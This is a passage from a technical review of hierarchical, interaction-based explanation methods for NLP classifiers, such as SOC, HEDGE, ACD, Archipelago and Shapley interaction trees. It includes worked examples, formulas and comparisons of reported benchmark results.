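| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Direct Feed | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Training-set average | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Contextual decomposition, Singh and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
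| Contextual decomposition, Murdoch and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT. On the LSTM, it is about level with Direct Feed for phrases, and Direct Feed needs only one run instead of 40. Most methods also get similar word scores on the LSTM, so the benefit of sampling shows mainly on BERT, the deeper network.

The BERT word scores are good evidence that averaging over contexts matters. Occlusion in the original sentence scores 0.22, and averaging over training sentences raises this to 0.52. For phrases, averaging raises the score only from 0.41 to 0.47, as one would expect if long phrases rarely recur. Sampling the neighbouring words raises the scores further, to 0.63 for words and 0.66 for phrases. Jin and colleagues found that replacing the neighbouring words with padding gave much worse results than sampling them, for a window of the same size. Widening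 the window helped at first and then made little difference.

The evidence for non-additivity is weaker, because GradSHAP is additive and still ties with SCD at 0.60 on BERT phrases. A correlation over all phrases may be insensitive to the few that contain a negation or a reversal, but that would make it a poor test of the property that is supposed to distinguish hierarchical methods.

The reference points also favour context-independent scores. A linear classifier has one weight per word for the whole data set, so its weights can't depend on context. The training-set average correlated best with these weights in four of the six combinations of model and data set, with a correlation of 0.91 for the LSTM on Yelp. Similarly, people's ratings describe the sentiment of a phrase, not its effect on a particular prediction. Occlusion measures that effect, and its scores may be correct even when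 they correlate weakly with the ratings.

More generally, an explanation can agree with people's judgments without being faithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and warns that confusing the two is dangerous.

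A faithful explanation can disagree with human ratings. An LSTM in *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) appeared to treat "too" with "bad", and "only" with "worse", as positive combinations. A faithful explanation of this network would give those pairs positive scores, which would lower its correlation with human ratings. SOC's higher correlations are therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that BERT interprets phrases as people do. This is plausible for most phrases, since BERT classified 92% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, but the exceptions are the cases that an explanation should reveal.

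### The cluster still leaves a hole

SOC varies the neighbouring words naturally but still masks the cluster with padding tokens. Kim, Yi and colleagues object in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) that half of SOC's inputs are therefore still unlike the training data. Their example is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, so occlusion attributes a noticeable share of the prediction to a comma.

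The effect of removing a word can also depend on the label. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Every word in "It's a masterpiece" then looks important, because removing any of them changes the prediction to negative. Every word in a negative review looks irrelevant, because the prediction stays negative when a word is removed.

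Both groups propose replacing the word itself with likely alternatives, using BERT as the language model, while leaving its neighbours alone. In the version of Kim and colleagues, the output without word i is

Σ p(label | text with w in position i) · p(w | the other words)

where the sum runs over possible replacements w. BERT has more than 30,000 tokens, so they drop candidates with a probability below a small threshold. On SST-2, the average score of words that people had rated neutral fell from 0.175 with padding to 0.053. The method extends to clusters by filling several positions one after another.

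Resampling a word, however, measures something different from removing it. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt found that "forced" mattered only under resampling. Deleting it left the classifier's prediction negative, but the language model often suggested replacements such as "warm", "beautiful" or "nice", many of which made the prediction positive. The resampling score compares "forced" with what a reviewer might have written in its place. Across SST-2, the correlation between their resampling scores and those from deletion was only 0.52.

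The language model may also restore the evidence the experimenter wanted to remove. If it replaces "great" with "wonderful", the output hardly changes and "great" looks unimportant. *ICE* (2026) raises a related concern that replacement words in faithfulness tests may preserve some of the signal. For SOC, Jin and colleagues considered filling the cluster's position with a second round of sampling, but found no evidence that this improved the results.

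Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain more precisely why unnatural inputs are a problem. Removing the words really does change the model's output, but people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. If the training data never contained a mask token, the output for that token depends largely on other things, such as the random numbers from which training started. The same word could therefore get different scores in two networks trained on the same data.

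Hase and colleagues removed random words from SST-2 and from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by logical relation, and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa kept. The two best methods were blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token. With BERT on SST-2, setting the word vectors to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. Averaging over sampled replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may be weaker evidence against resampling than it seems, because the study uses accuracy to measure how natural the inputs are, and a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by adding evidence for the wrong label.

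Their own solution is to train the model partly on texts with most of the words removed. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts and 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. But it produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain one already in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead trains a single linear layer on the outputs of the unchanged model, which is possible even when a company provides only those outputs.

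Researchers still disagree about masking in large language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token for each model and holds that this removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues instead that models that generate text one token after another never learn to treat a padding token or a zero vector as missing information. Its own model is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token does represent missing information. The argument of Hase and colleagues supports this distinction, because it depends on whether the model has learned from data what a mask stands for.

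### One prediction or the average prediction

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes hierarchical explanation a global problem, one about the model's average behaviour instead of a single prediction. They argue that the tree connects the two, because its clusters come from the text being explained and the changes in their scores from level to level show how that text produced its result.

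This method works better near the top of the tree than near the bottom. The cluster that contains the whole text has no neighbours to vary, so its score is the model's real output minus the output for a fully masked text. A single word has the most neighbours to vary. Test sentences that Tsang and colleagues drew from the film-review collection behind SST-2 had about 16 words on average, so varying a window of 10 words can replace most of a sentence, and the single word's score then mostly describes its usual effect.

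Li and colleagues found that their LSTM did better on the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" when they removed "skip", so occlusion shows that the word hurt this prediction. SOC would probably also give "skip" a negative score, but for a different reason, which is that the word is usually negative in reviews. In a sentence where the model had understood "skip work" as praise, only occlusion could show this in the score for "skip" itself. In the SOC tree, the reader would have to find it in the score of a larger cluster.

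Another option is to score the two questions separately, as *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) does for the sentence "I hate women", which a classifier labels as hateful. The necessity of "women" is the share of altered sentences in which changing that word changes the prediction. Its sufficiency is the share in which the prediction stays the same when "women" remains and other words change. A high sufficiency would mean that the classifier tends to call sentences hateful just because they mention women, a serious fault that occlusion in the original sentence can't identify.

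Chen and colleagues disagree about context, writing that the interaction between two words or phrases is "closely dependent on the context". They therefore measure interactions with different combinations of the neighbouring spans present. But they score each cluster by feeding it to the model alone, so its score does not depend on context at all. Both groups thus want the score of "very good" to be independent of the surrounding words, but they disagree about whether the effect of joining it to "not" should be too.

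Tsang and colleagues tested whether such effects are stable. Their method runs a model on thousands of altered copies of a text and fits small neural networks to the outputs to find which words interact. They call an interaction context-free if it keeps the same sign wherever it occurs. In an LSTM trained on film reviews, the interactions between certain pairs of words almost always kept their sign, however many words separated the pair. They then retrained the network to reverse a pair's effect in a single sentence. The effect also reversed in almost all the other sentences, while average accuracy fell by only 1.5%, so the network seems to have stored the combination in one place instead of learning it separately for each context.

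An English-to-French transformer behaved similarly. French uses "cet" for "this" before a masculine noun that starts with a vowel sound, and the pair "this" and "event" made "cet" more likely in all 38 sentences where the method detected the interaction. This supports Jin and colleagues for some word pairs, but a constant sign doesn't guarantee a constant score, since "not" may reverse "good" in every sentence but by very different amounts.

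## Measuring how strongly two clusters interact

An interaction is the change that one cluster makes to the effect of another. In the table for "not very good", "good" raises the classifier's score by 2 on its own but lowers it by 1 next to "not". "Not" therefore changes the effect of "good" by −3. If v stands for the model's output when it sees only the listed clusters, the same calculation for any clusters A and B is

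[v(A and B) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(neither)] = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This is the second difference, a difference between two differences. Its last term matters when the model gives a blank text a nonzero score. Both v(A) and v(B) include that score, so subtracting both removes it one time too many, and the last term adds it back. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so "good" also changes the effect of "not" by −3.

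The result depends on which other words are present. If "very" stays in the text throughout, the interaction between "not" and "good" is −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4.

| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very, good | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not, very | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| not, good | −3 | −4 | −3.5 |

Adding "very" to "good" raises the score by 1 when "not" is absent, but makes no difference when "not" is present, because "not good" and "not very good" both score −2.

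### Averaging over the rest of the text

The last column of the table is the Shapley interaction index, which Chen and colleagues use to decide where to split a text, though they consider only neighbouring spans as context. For two clusters i and j among n, the index is

I(i, j) = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!] · Δ(i, j, S)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other clusters, and Δ(i, j, S) is the second difference with S present. The weights give every size of context the same total weight. Three words allow only two contexts for each pair, the empty one and the third word, so each counts for half.

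A positive interaction means that two clusters together push the output higher than the sum of their separate effects, but both clusters can still be unfavourable. Suppose "bad" scores −2, "awful" scores −2 and the two together score −3. Their interaction is +1, because the second word lowers the score by only 1 once the first is present. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this pair of words to argue that an interaction should never serve as a cluster's attribution score. A negative interaction is just as ambiguous. It can come from a reversal, as with "not" and "good", or from an overlap between two words of praise, and you need the clusters' own scores to tell which.

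The index takes a lot of computation because the other n − 2 words form 2ⁿ⁻² contexts for each pair, or 262,144 in a 20-word sentence. Pairs share many masked texts, but computing the index for all pairs in that sentence still takes about a million runs of the model, and each extra word doubles the number.

Researchers therefore estimate the index from a sample of masked texts. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the sampled outputs and then calculate the trees' interactions exactly. On 54 datasets, this gave lower errors than earlier estimators. The method can also correct for the trees' mistakes, but for groups of k words in a text of n words, the variance of that correction grows with nᵏ⁻¹. For a text of 50 words, that factor is 50 for pairs and 2,500 for groups of three, so Thies and colleagues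 recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

### When three clusters act together

Each pair's interaction in the table falls by 1 when the third word is added. This −1 is the three-way interaction, the part of the phrase's score that no single word or pair explains. It equals the score of the whole phrase, minus the total for the three pairs, plus the total for the three single words, minus the score of the blank text: −2 − 0 + 1 − 0 = −1.

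Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that a Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the words in it. The Shapley value of "good" is the 2 it contributes alone, plus half of its −3 interaction with "not", half of its +1 interaction with "very" and a third of the −1 interaction among all three words, which adds up to 0.67, as before. The word scores don't show the reversal because half of the −3 goes to "not" and the other half cancels most of the 2 that "good" contributes alone.

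The pairwise index also adds half of any three-way interaction to each pair, so the scores don't show which kind of interaction produced them. Suppose three words add 4 when all are present and nothing otherwise, as the words of an idiom might. The index for each pair is then 2, the average of 0 without the third word and 4 with it. It would also be 2 if each pair added 2 regardless of the third word, although the three words together would then add 6 rather than 4. If a pair's interaction is +2 in one context and −2 in the other, the index is 0, as though the words didn't interact.

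### Interaction trees

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, measure the interaction inside a span of any length and use it to build a tree. They compare what the span contributes as one unit with what its words contribute separately:

B(S) = φ([S]) − Σ φ(a)

φ([S]) is the Shapley value of the span S when its words always enter together. φ(a) is the Shapley value of each word a in the span when the span's other words stay masked. Zhang and colleagues call B the interaction benefit, although it can be negative.

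For "very good", the only other word is "not". The unit adds 3 if it enters first and −1 if it enters after "not", an average of 1. "Very" averages 0 and "good" averages 0.5, so the benefit is 1 − (0 + 0.5) = 0.5. This equals the Shapley interaction index, as it always does for a pair of words. For the whole phrase, the benefit is −2 − (−1 + 0 + 2) = −3.

The benefit of a span is the benefit within its left part, plus the benefit within its right part, plus the interaction between the parts. If the parts are "not" and "very good", then −3 = 0 + 0.5 − 3.5. The −3.5 has two sources:

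- Combinations that include words from both parts contribute −4.
- The change in the interaction inside "very good" contributes 0.5, since that interaction is 1 when "not" stays masked and 0.5 when "not" can be present.

Every merger in a tree has its own between-part interaction, and these interactions add up to the benefit of the whole text. In this tree they are 0.5 and −3.5.

The tree grows from single words. At each step, the algorithm merges the two adjacent nodes a and b with the largest value of

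r = |B_ab| / (|B_ab| + |B_a′a| + |B_bb′| + |φ_a| + |φ_b|)

where a′ and b′ are the neighbours on either side, B_ab is the interaction between a and b, and φ_a and φ_b are the nodes' own Shapley values. A pair therefore needs an interaction that is strong compared with its members' other effects. For "not" and "very", r is 0.5/4 = 0.13. For "very" and "good", it is 0.5/1.83 = 0.27, so the algorithm joins "very good" first, as a reader would hope.

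A second ratio, s, measures the interactions that a merger leaves out. It has the same denominator, but its numerator is |B_a′a| + |B_bb′|, the interactions with the neighbours. For "very good" it is also 0.27. But s includes only interactions between adjacent nodes, so it omits the strongest one in the phrase, the −3.5 between "not" and "good".

Zhang and colleagues measured how often merging only neighbours goes wrong, counting a merger as wrong if some non-adjacent pair had a higher ratio than the pair the algorithm joined. The first merger in "not very good" is wrong because "not" and "good" have a ratio of 0.44, higher than that of the pair joined. On SST-2, the error rate for BERT was 0% in the first three mergers and 3% in the next two. For an LSTM it reached 19%, so the restriction to neighbours is safer for some networks than for others. *Using Shapley interactions to understand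 how models use structure* (2024) offers some support for the restriction. It reports that interactions between words weaken with grammatical distance, but grammatical neighbours can be far apart in the text.

### Testing the trees

Nobody knows the true interactions inside BERT, so Zhang and colleagues also built 2,048 logical functions of 11 inputs, for which they knew the true groups. Half used AND operations at the first level and OR at the second, and the other half reversed the order. The table shows recall, the percentage of true groups that appeared in the tree.

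| Method | AND first | OR first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction tree | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Merge the largest signed pairwise interaction | 99.8 | 0 |
| Merge the largest absolute pairwise interaction | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| Splitting method of Chen and colleagues | 99.8 | 0 |

The zeros occur because the inputs of an OR have a negative interaction. An OR outputs 1 as soon as one input is on, so its second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A rule that joins inputs with the largest positive interaction will never join these early, and a rule that splits at the lowest value will separate them first. Text has the same structure when either of two words is enough for the prediction, as with "superb" and "moving" in a favourable review. Ignoring the sign helps, but the interaction tree does much better. Its binary trees contain many groups that are not in the original functions, so its F1 score, which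 also penalises extra groups, was only 45%.

The results on real classifiers were less decisive. Zhang and colleagues took the highest-scoring span in each SST-2 sentence, scattered its words through the rest of the sentence and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On BERT, the fall was 0.037 for interaction trees and 0.033 for the method of Chen and colleagues. On the LSTM, it was 0.036 and 0.004. The tree's advantage on BERT is small, and the method takes a lot of computation. The Shapley values became stable only with at least 1,000 samples, and BERT needed more than the other networks.

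The trees only partly match grammatical structure. For a BERT model that judges whether sentences are acceptable English, their F1 agreement with a parser's trees was 36%, compared with 15% for random trees. On SST-2, BERT's agreement was 18%, barely above the 16% for random trees. In one negative review, the tree joined "inconsistent" and "emotional" early and showed that "inconsistent" turned "emotional" from positive to negative.

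### Scores with a direction

A second difference can't show which of two words dominates the other, because it is the same in both directions. Bivariate Shapley, from Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, measures the effect of word i when word j is already present:

E(i given j) = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

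The sum runs over the sets S that contain j but not i. This is the ordinary Shapley calculation restricted to the orders in which j comes before i. In "not very good", "not" scores −2.33 given "good", while "good" scores only −0.5 given "not".

A score of 0 for i given j means that j makes i redundant. "Very" given "not" scores 0, whereas "not" given "very" scores −1.83, so "not" makes "very" redundant but "very" doesn't make "not" redundant. Masoomi and colleagues found the same pattern in a network's prediction for "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". "Worst" made "surprisingly" redundant but "surprisingly" didn't make "worst" redundant, while "worst" and "awful" each made the other redundant. Neither a list of word scores nor a symmetric interaction score can show which word makes the other redundant. But the score is an average, so a word that helps in some contexts and hurts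 in others can also get 0.

The experiments support the idea better for images than for text. On pictures of handwritten digits, masking the 78% of the input marked as redundant left every prediction unchanged, while masking the other 22% reduced accuracy to 13%. On film reviews, only 3.5% of the words were marked as redundant. Masking them changed nothing, but masking the other 96.5% would damage almost any classifier. Scoring all pairs in one review took 207 seconds by sampling and 1.9 seconds with a slightly less accurate approximation.

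Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, object that Bivariate Shapley produces noisy interaction scores, because different subsets can share several words, and that it ignores interactions among larger groups. Their measure, ASIV (asymmetric Shapley interaction value), subtracts the effect of i without j from its effect with j and averages the result over contexts. For two single words, however, this subtraction is the second difference, and the weights depend only on the size of the context, so an exact calculation would give the same score in both directions. The differences they report, such as 0.044 and 0.015 for "not" and "might" in one review, must come from something other than the formula, perhaps random sampling.

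ASIV did best in a deletion test on SST-2. After Lu and colleagues turned the pairwise scores into a ranking of words, deleting the top 20% lowered BERT's probability for its predicted class by 0.193. Archipelago, the method of Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, came second with 0.106. The method of Chen and colleagues scored 0.065, but they had reported 0.479 for BERT on the same data. A gap that large makes the comparison hard to trust, and a ranking of single words is weak evidence about interactions anyway.

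*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) later changed the definition by subtracting a word's average interaction with everything else. The score then depends on direction, but only because each direction subtracts a different average from the same symmetric interaction. If "not" interacts strongly with many words and "good" with few, the score from "not" to "good" will be lower than the score from "good" to "not".

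### Archipelago

Archipelago uses separate formulas to find groups and to score them. It finds groups by computing the second difference for each pair of words, adjacent or not, in two contexts, one with all the other words present and one with none of them, and then averaging the squares of the two results. In "not very good", "not" and "good" get (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, while the other two pairs each get 0.5. Squaring prevents positive and negative interactions from cancelling, but it loses the sign.

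With two contexts, the search needs 422 distinct runs of the model for a 20-word sentence instead of about a million. But it may miss interactions that appear only when an intermediate number of words is present. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides some reassurance. In networks for text, images and other data, interactions were strong when few or nearly all of the other inputs were present, and weak in between. But these results were averaged over all contexts of the same size. There are far more contexts of intermediate size, so opposite effects may have cancelled there.

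After finding the strongest pairs, Archipelago merges any that share a word. In the example, keeping only the top pair gives the groups "not good" and "very", while keeping two merges everything into one group. The user has to choose how many pairs to keep, and Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu kept three for text. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Archipelago as a comparison method on images, fixed the number of groups at five. Archipelago produces one set of separate groups instead of a tree, so it doesn't show how small clusters build up into larger ones.

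Archipelago scores a cluster by running the model on that cluster alone and subtracting the output for a blank text. On BERT, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of phrases, against 0.79 for Sampling and Occlusion and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The comparison used the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The index's low correlation is unsurprising because it measures interaction, not sentiment. Archipelago's success is harder to explain, because Direct Feed also keeps only the cluster and did poorly on BERT in Jin and colleagues' tests. One difference is that Archipelago replaces the removed words with underscores, while Direct Feed blocks attention to them.

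### Group scores from gradients

Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), from Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, avoids deleting words. It moves the input's word vectors in small steps from a blank baseline b to their real values x. At each step it measures how fast the output changes in the direction of the chosen group, and it averages these rates:

IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + α(x − b)) · z_S/‖z_S‖ dα

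where ∇f is the gradient of the output and z_S is x − b with every entry outside the group set to 0. The absolute value, divided by the total for all groups, is the group's "dividend". A group's final score is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller groups inside it.

The same gradients are used for every group, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps instead of the number of masked texts. But the user must supply the groups, and Sikdar and colleagues took them from a grammatical parse of the sentence. They declined to run deletion tests because masked texts are unlike the training data, but the points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real texts either.

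Because no dividend is negative, a larger group cannot score lower than a group inside it. The score still rises when "not" reverses "good", so showing the reversal requires a separate sign.

A more basic problem is that the dividend doesn't measure interaction. The rate of change in a group's direction is the sum of its members' separate contributions, divided by the length of z_S. For the function x₁ + x₂, whose parts don't interact, moving both inputs from 0 to 1 gives the pair an IDG of √2. In practice, the group dividends can also be tiny. In Sikdar and colleagues' example, "Frenetic but not really funny", the scores of "not", "really" and "funny" are 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453, and the score for "not really funny" is 0.454.

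## Building the tree from neighbouring words

A method still has to build a tree from the interaction scores. If every cluster has to be a span, a ten-word sentence allows 4,862 binary trees and a 20-word sentence allows about 1.8 billion, so comparing them all is impractical. The two founding methods are greedy, meaning they make the choice that looks best at each step and never undo it. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from Singh and colleagues, merges single words into larger clusters, while HEDGE (hierarchical explanation via divisive generation), from Chen, Zheng and Ji, splits the whole text into smaller ones.

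### Merging upwards

ACD keeps a queue of candidate groups and works through it in rounds:

1. Score every word on its own and put the words in the queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top groups out of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word, on the left or on the right.
4. Put the extended phrases in the queue, ranked by gain, which is the score of the longer phrase minus the score of the phrase it grew from.
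5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree includes every word.

We can run this on "not very good" with the invented positive-minus-negative scores from before. "Good" has the highest score, 2, so it enters the tree first. Its only neighbour is "very", and "very good" scores 3, a gain of 1. That gain is higher than the scores of "very" (0) and "not" (−1), so "very good" enters next. Adding "not" would lower the score from 3 to −2, a gain of −5, so the whole phrase goes to the back of the queue. "Very" is already in a larger group, so "not" is the last single word to enter. The whole phrase then completes the tree, with "very good" below it.

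Singh and colleagues note that ACD's hierarchies are class-specific, so the tree depends on which label the scores refer to. To explain why the model called this phrase negative, one could reverse every sign. "Not" would then have the highest score, 1. Extending it to "not very" gains 0, which is more than the −2 for "good", and extending that to the whole phrase gains 1. This tree joins "not" and "very" first and never contains "very good".

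The gain, which Singh and colleagues call an interaction score, equals the interaction defined in the previous section plus the added word's own score. This is because it subtracts the score of the original phrase but not that of the added word. Suppose "great" and "fun" each score 2 and "great fun" scores 4. The words don't interact, yet extending "great" to "great fun" gains 2, more than the 1 that "very good" gains from a real interaction. ACD therefore tends to extend phrases towards strong words, whether or not the words affect each other. In a later summary, Singh and colleagues define the interaction as the score of the combined group minus the scores of "the original groups". If that means subtracting both groups' scores, the problem disappears, but the published algorithm subtracts only one.

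The threshold k controls how many groups leave the queue in each round. Singh and colleagues set it to 90 for text and 95 for images, and describe it as selecting all groups within k% of the highest-scoring one. Their pseudocode instead selects groups above the kth percentile, which for k = 90 means the top tenth of the queue. The difference matters when reimplementing the method, because raising k selects more groups under the description but fewer under the pseudocode. Both versions give the tree above for "not very good", where one group scores well above the others in every round.

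Because phrases grow one word at a time, ACD's clusters can end in odd places. In one of Singh and colleagues' diagrams, which explains a prediction for a review of a Peter Pan sequel, "classic disney adaptation" grows into "classic disney adaptation of", then "classic disney adaptation of j.m. barrie". The middle cluster isn't a natural phrase, though it may still correctly show where the score changed. The diagrams also show two long phrases joining near the top of a tree. The written steps don't include such a merger, so presumably phrases that grow until they touch become one.

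### The same procedure with other scores

Singh and colleagues point out that these steps work with any method of scoring groups, and for any predictive model. They use contextual decomposition, which splits the network's activations. One advantage of this method is that the top cluster's score equals the model's output, because the cluster contains every word and leaves no remainder.

The choice of score can greatly affect the tree. Singh and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network give a wrong answer. They ranked the pixels in the original and altered versions of each image by when they joined the hierarchy, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for 100 predictions for each of five kinds of attack.

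The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 with contextual decomposition, but only from 0.13 to 0.26 when the same merging procedure used occlusion scores, so merging alone doesn't make a hierarchy stable. However, the test compares only the order in which pixels joined, so two quite different sets of clusters could still correlate well, and Singh and colleagues did not repeat it on text. A stable hierarchy may also be incorrect, since a faithful explanation should arguably change when an attack changes the prediction.

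### Splitting downwards

HEDGE begins with the whole text as one span. At each step it considers every place where it could cut one of the current spans in two, and makes the cut where the two sides interact least. Each cut adds one level to the hierarchy, and after n − 1 cuts only single words remain. If P is the current set of spans, the rule is

min over spans s in P, min over cut points j in s, of φ(left part, right part | P)

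The inner minimum gives the weakest point inside each span, and the outer minimum determines which span to cut. The function φ is the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between the two parts over different contexts.

A full average would include every combination of the other spans, so ten other spans would mean 1,024 contexts. Chen and colleagues allow only m = 2 neighbouring spans to vary. With one on each side, there are four contexts: neither neighbour present, only the left one, only the right one, or both. The index gives a weight of one third each to the contexts with neither or both neighbours, and one sixth each to the contexts with only one. The number of contexts therefore does not grow with the number of spans, but HEDGE ignores any influence from further away, such as an "although" at the start of a long sentence.

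The interaction decides only where to cut. For the score that the reader sees, HEDGE feeds each span s to the model alone and computes

ψ(s) = f_ŷ(s) − max f_y(s), over all labels y other than ŷ

where ŷ is the label the model predicted for the whole text and f_y is its output for label y. The sign has a simple meaning. A positive score means that the model would predict the same label from this span alone, and a negative score means that it would predict a different one. With more than two labels, the best rival can change from span to span. Two spans in a question classifier might have the same score even though one narrowly beats "person" and the other narrowly beats "place".

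The model calls "not very good" negative, so HEDGE works with outputs for the negative label, and every score in the table changes sign. There are two possible cuts. The interaction between "not" and "very good" is 2 − 1 − (−3) = 4, and the interaction between "not very" and "good" is 2 − 1 − (−2) = 3. HEDGE makes the weaker cut and separates "good":

| Level | Clusters and their scores for the negative label |
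| --- | --- |
| Top | not very good (2) |
| Middle | not very (1), good (−2) |
| Bottom | not (1), very (0), good (−2) |

A reader can see that "good" counted against the prediction and that the rest of the phrase outweighed it, but not that "very" strengthened the praise.

### One model, two trees

ACD, run on the positive scores, joined "very good" first, while HEDGE cut "very" away from "good". The difference is only partly due to direction, with ACD building up from words and HEDGE splitting the text down. To separate the causes, we can use the ordinary interaction in both directions, merging the neighbouring pair with the largest value and cutting where the value is smallest.

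| Interaction used | First merger | First cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed, positive label | very good (1, against 0) | not / very good (−4, against −3) |
| Signed, negative label | not very (0, against −1) | not very / good (3, against 4) |
| Absolute value | very good (1, against 0) | not very / good (3, against 4) |

In the first two rows, merging and splitting give the same tree, and only the choice of label changes it. With signed scores, the two directions always agree when the text has only three words, because the interactions in the whole phrase add up to a fixed total. For the positive label, that total is −3. Joining "very good" first accounts for +1 and leaves −4 for the last merger, while joining "not very" first accounts for 0 and leaves −3. The pair with the highest score therefore leaves the lowest score between it and the third word. Absolute values don't add up to a fixed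 total, so the two directions can disagree about the same model, as they do in the last row.

With four or more words, merging and splitting can produce different trees even when both use signed values. Suppose the three neighbouring pairs in a four-word text have interactions of 2, 3 and 2, in order. The first and third words have an interaction of −2, as do the second and fourth, and the first and fourth words don't interact. Merging starts with the two middle words because they have the strongest interaction of any neighbours. Adding either outer word to that pair then brings a total interaction of 2 − 2 = 0. Splitting cuts where the total interaction between the two sides is lowest. That total is 0 for each outer cut and 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 for the middle cut, so splitting separates the middle words and leaves two pairs with an interaction of 2 each.

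Errors accumulate whether a method merges or splits. Chen and colleagues argue for splitting because, if an early merger joins the wrong words, every larger cluster above it contains the mistake. The four-word example shows how this could happen, since taking the 3 in the middle rules out both of the 2s. But the tree from splitting has lost the strongest neighbouring interaction in the text, and the smaller clusters can't recover it because a greedy method never rejoins words it has separated.

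This suggests choosing whether to merge or split according to which clusters matter most. Merging has the most freedom at the start, when it is joining short phrases, which is where one would look for a negated adjective or an intensifier. Splitting starts with long passages, so it should be better at finding where a review turns from praise to complaint. Its early inputs are also closer to normal text, since half a review is still fairly readable. A method that compares isolated pairs starts by running the model on one or two words, so its earliest decisions depend on the outputs we have least reason to trust. ACD with contextual decomposition avoids that problem because it scores each group with the full text in place.

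Chen and colleagues support their argument with one illustrated sentence, which can't show how often either direction goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues' interaction trees, which merge upwards, kept strongly interacting words together better than HEDGE did on all five networks they compared. But the trees also use a different measure of interaction, so the result is weak evidence about which direction is better.

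Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues casts some doubt on the worry about early mergers. On ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, the share of mergers that passed over a stronger non-adjacent pair rose steadily from 2% at the first merger to 16% at the fifth. On a convolutional network, it rose from 1% to 7%. The first mergers were therefore the most reliable by this measure, but it doesn't detect a bad choice between two neighbouring pairs, the kind of error in the four-word example. A direct test would build trees in both directions from the same model, with the same cluster scores and interactions, and compare them over a whole data set.

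### When a strong interaction counts as a weak one

HEDGE is meant to split text where the interaction between words is weakest, but its printed objective minimises the signed interaction score, not its magnitude. A score of −3 therefore counts as weaker than a score of 0, so HEDGE will separate two words that strongly counteract each other before two that don't interact.

Suppose a model rates the review "the plot is not good but the acting is superb" as positive, and only "not" and "good" interact, by −3. Every other cut has an interaction of 0, so HEDGE first cuts between "not" and "good". This puts "good" in the second half, "good but the acting is superb", and in the rest of the hierarchy it appears as evidence for the prediction. A reader would conclude that the negation had not affected the model's prediction, even though "not" and "good" had the strongest interaction in the sentence.

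The same rule works well when a negation supports the prediction. In "not very good", the reversal pushes the model towards the predicted label, so the interaction is positive and HEDGE favours keeping the words together. The rule fails for negations that go against the prediction and for redundant evidence such as "superb" and "moving". The interaction is negative in both cases.

The signed rule is defensible if the aim is to find words that work together in favour of the predicted label. That aim is reasonable but narrower than showing how the model combined the words, and a reader would need to know that the tree leaves out the combinations that worked against the label.

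This is why HEDGE recovered none of the true groups in Zhang and colleagues' logical functions with ORs at the first level. Signed merging failed in the same way, which is consistent with the three-word result, in which signed merging and signed splitting give the same tree.

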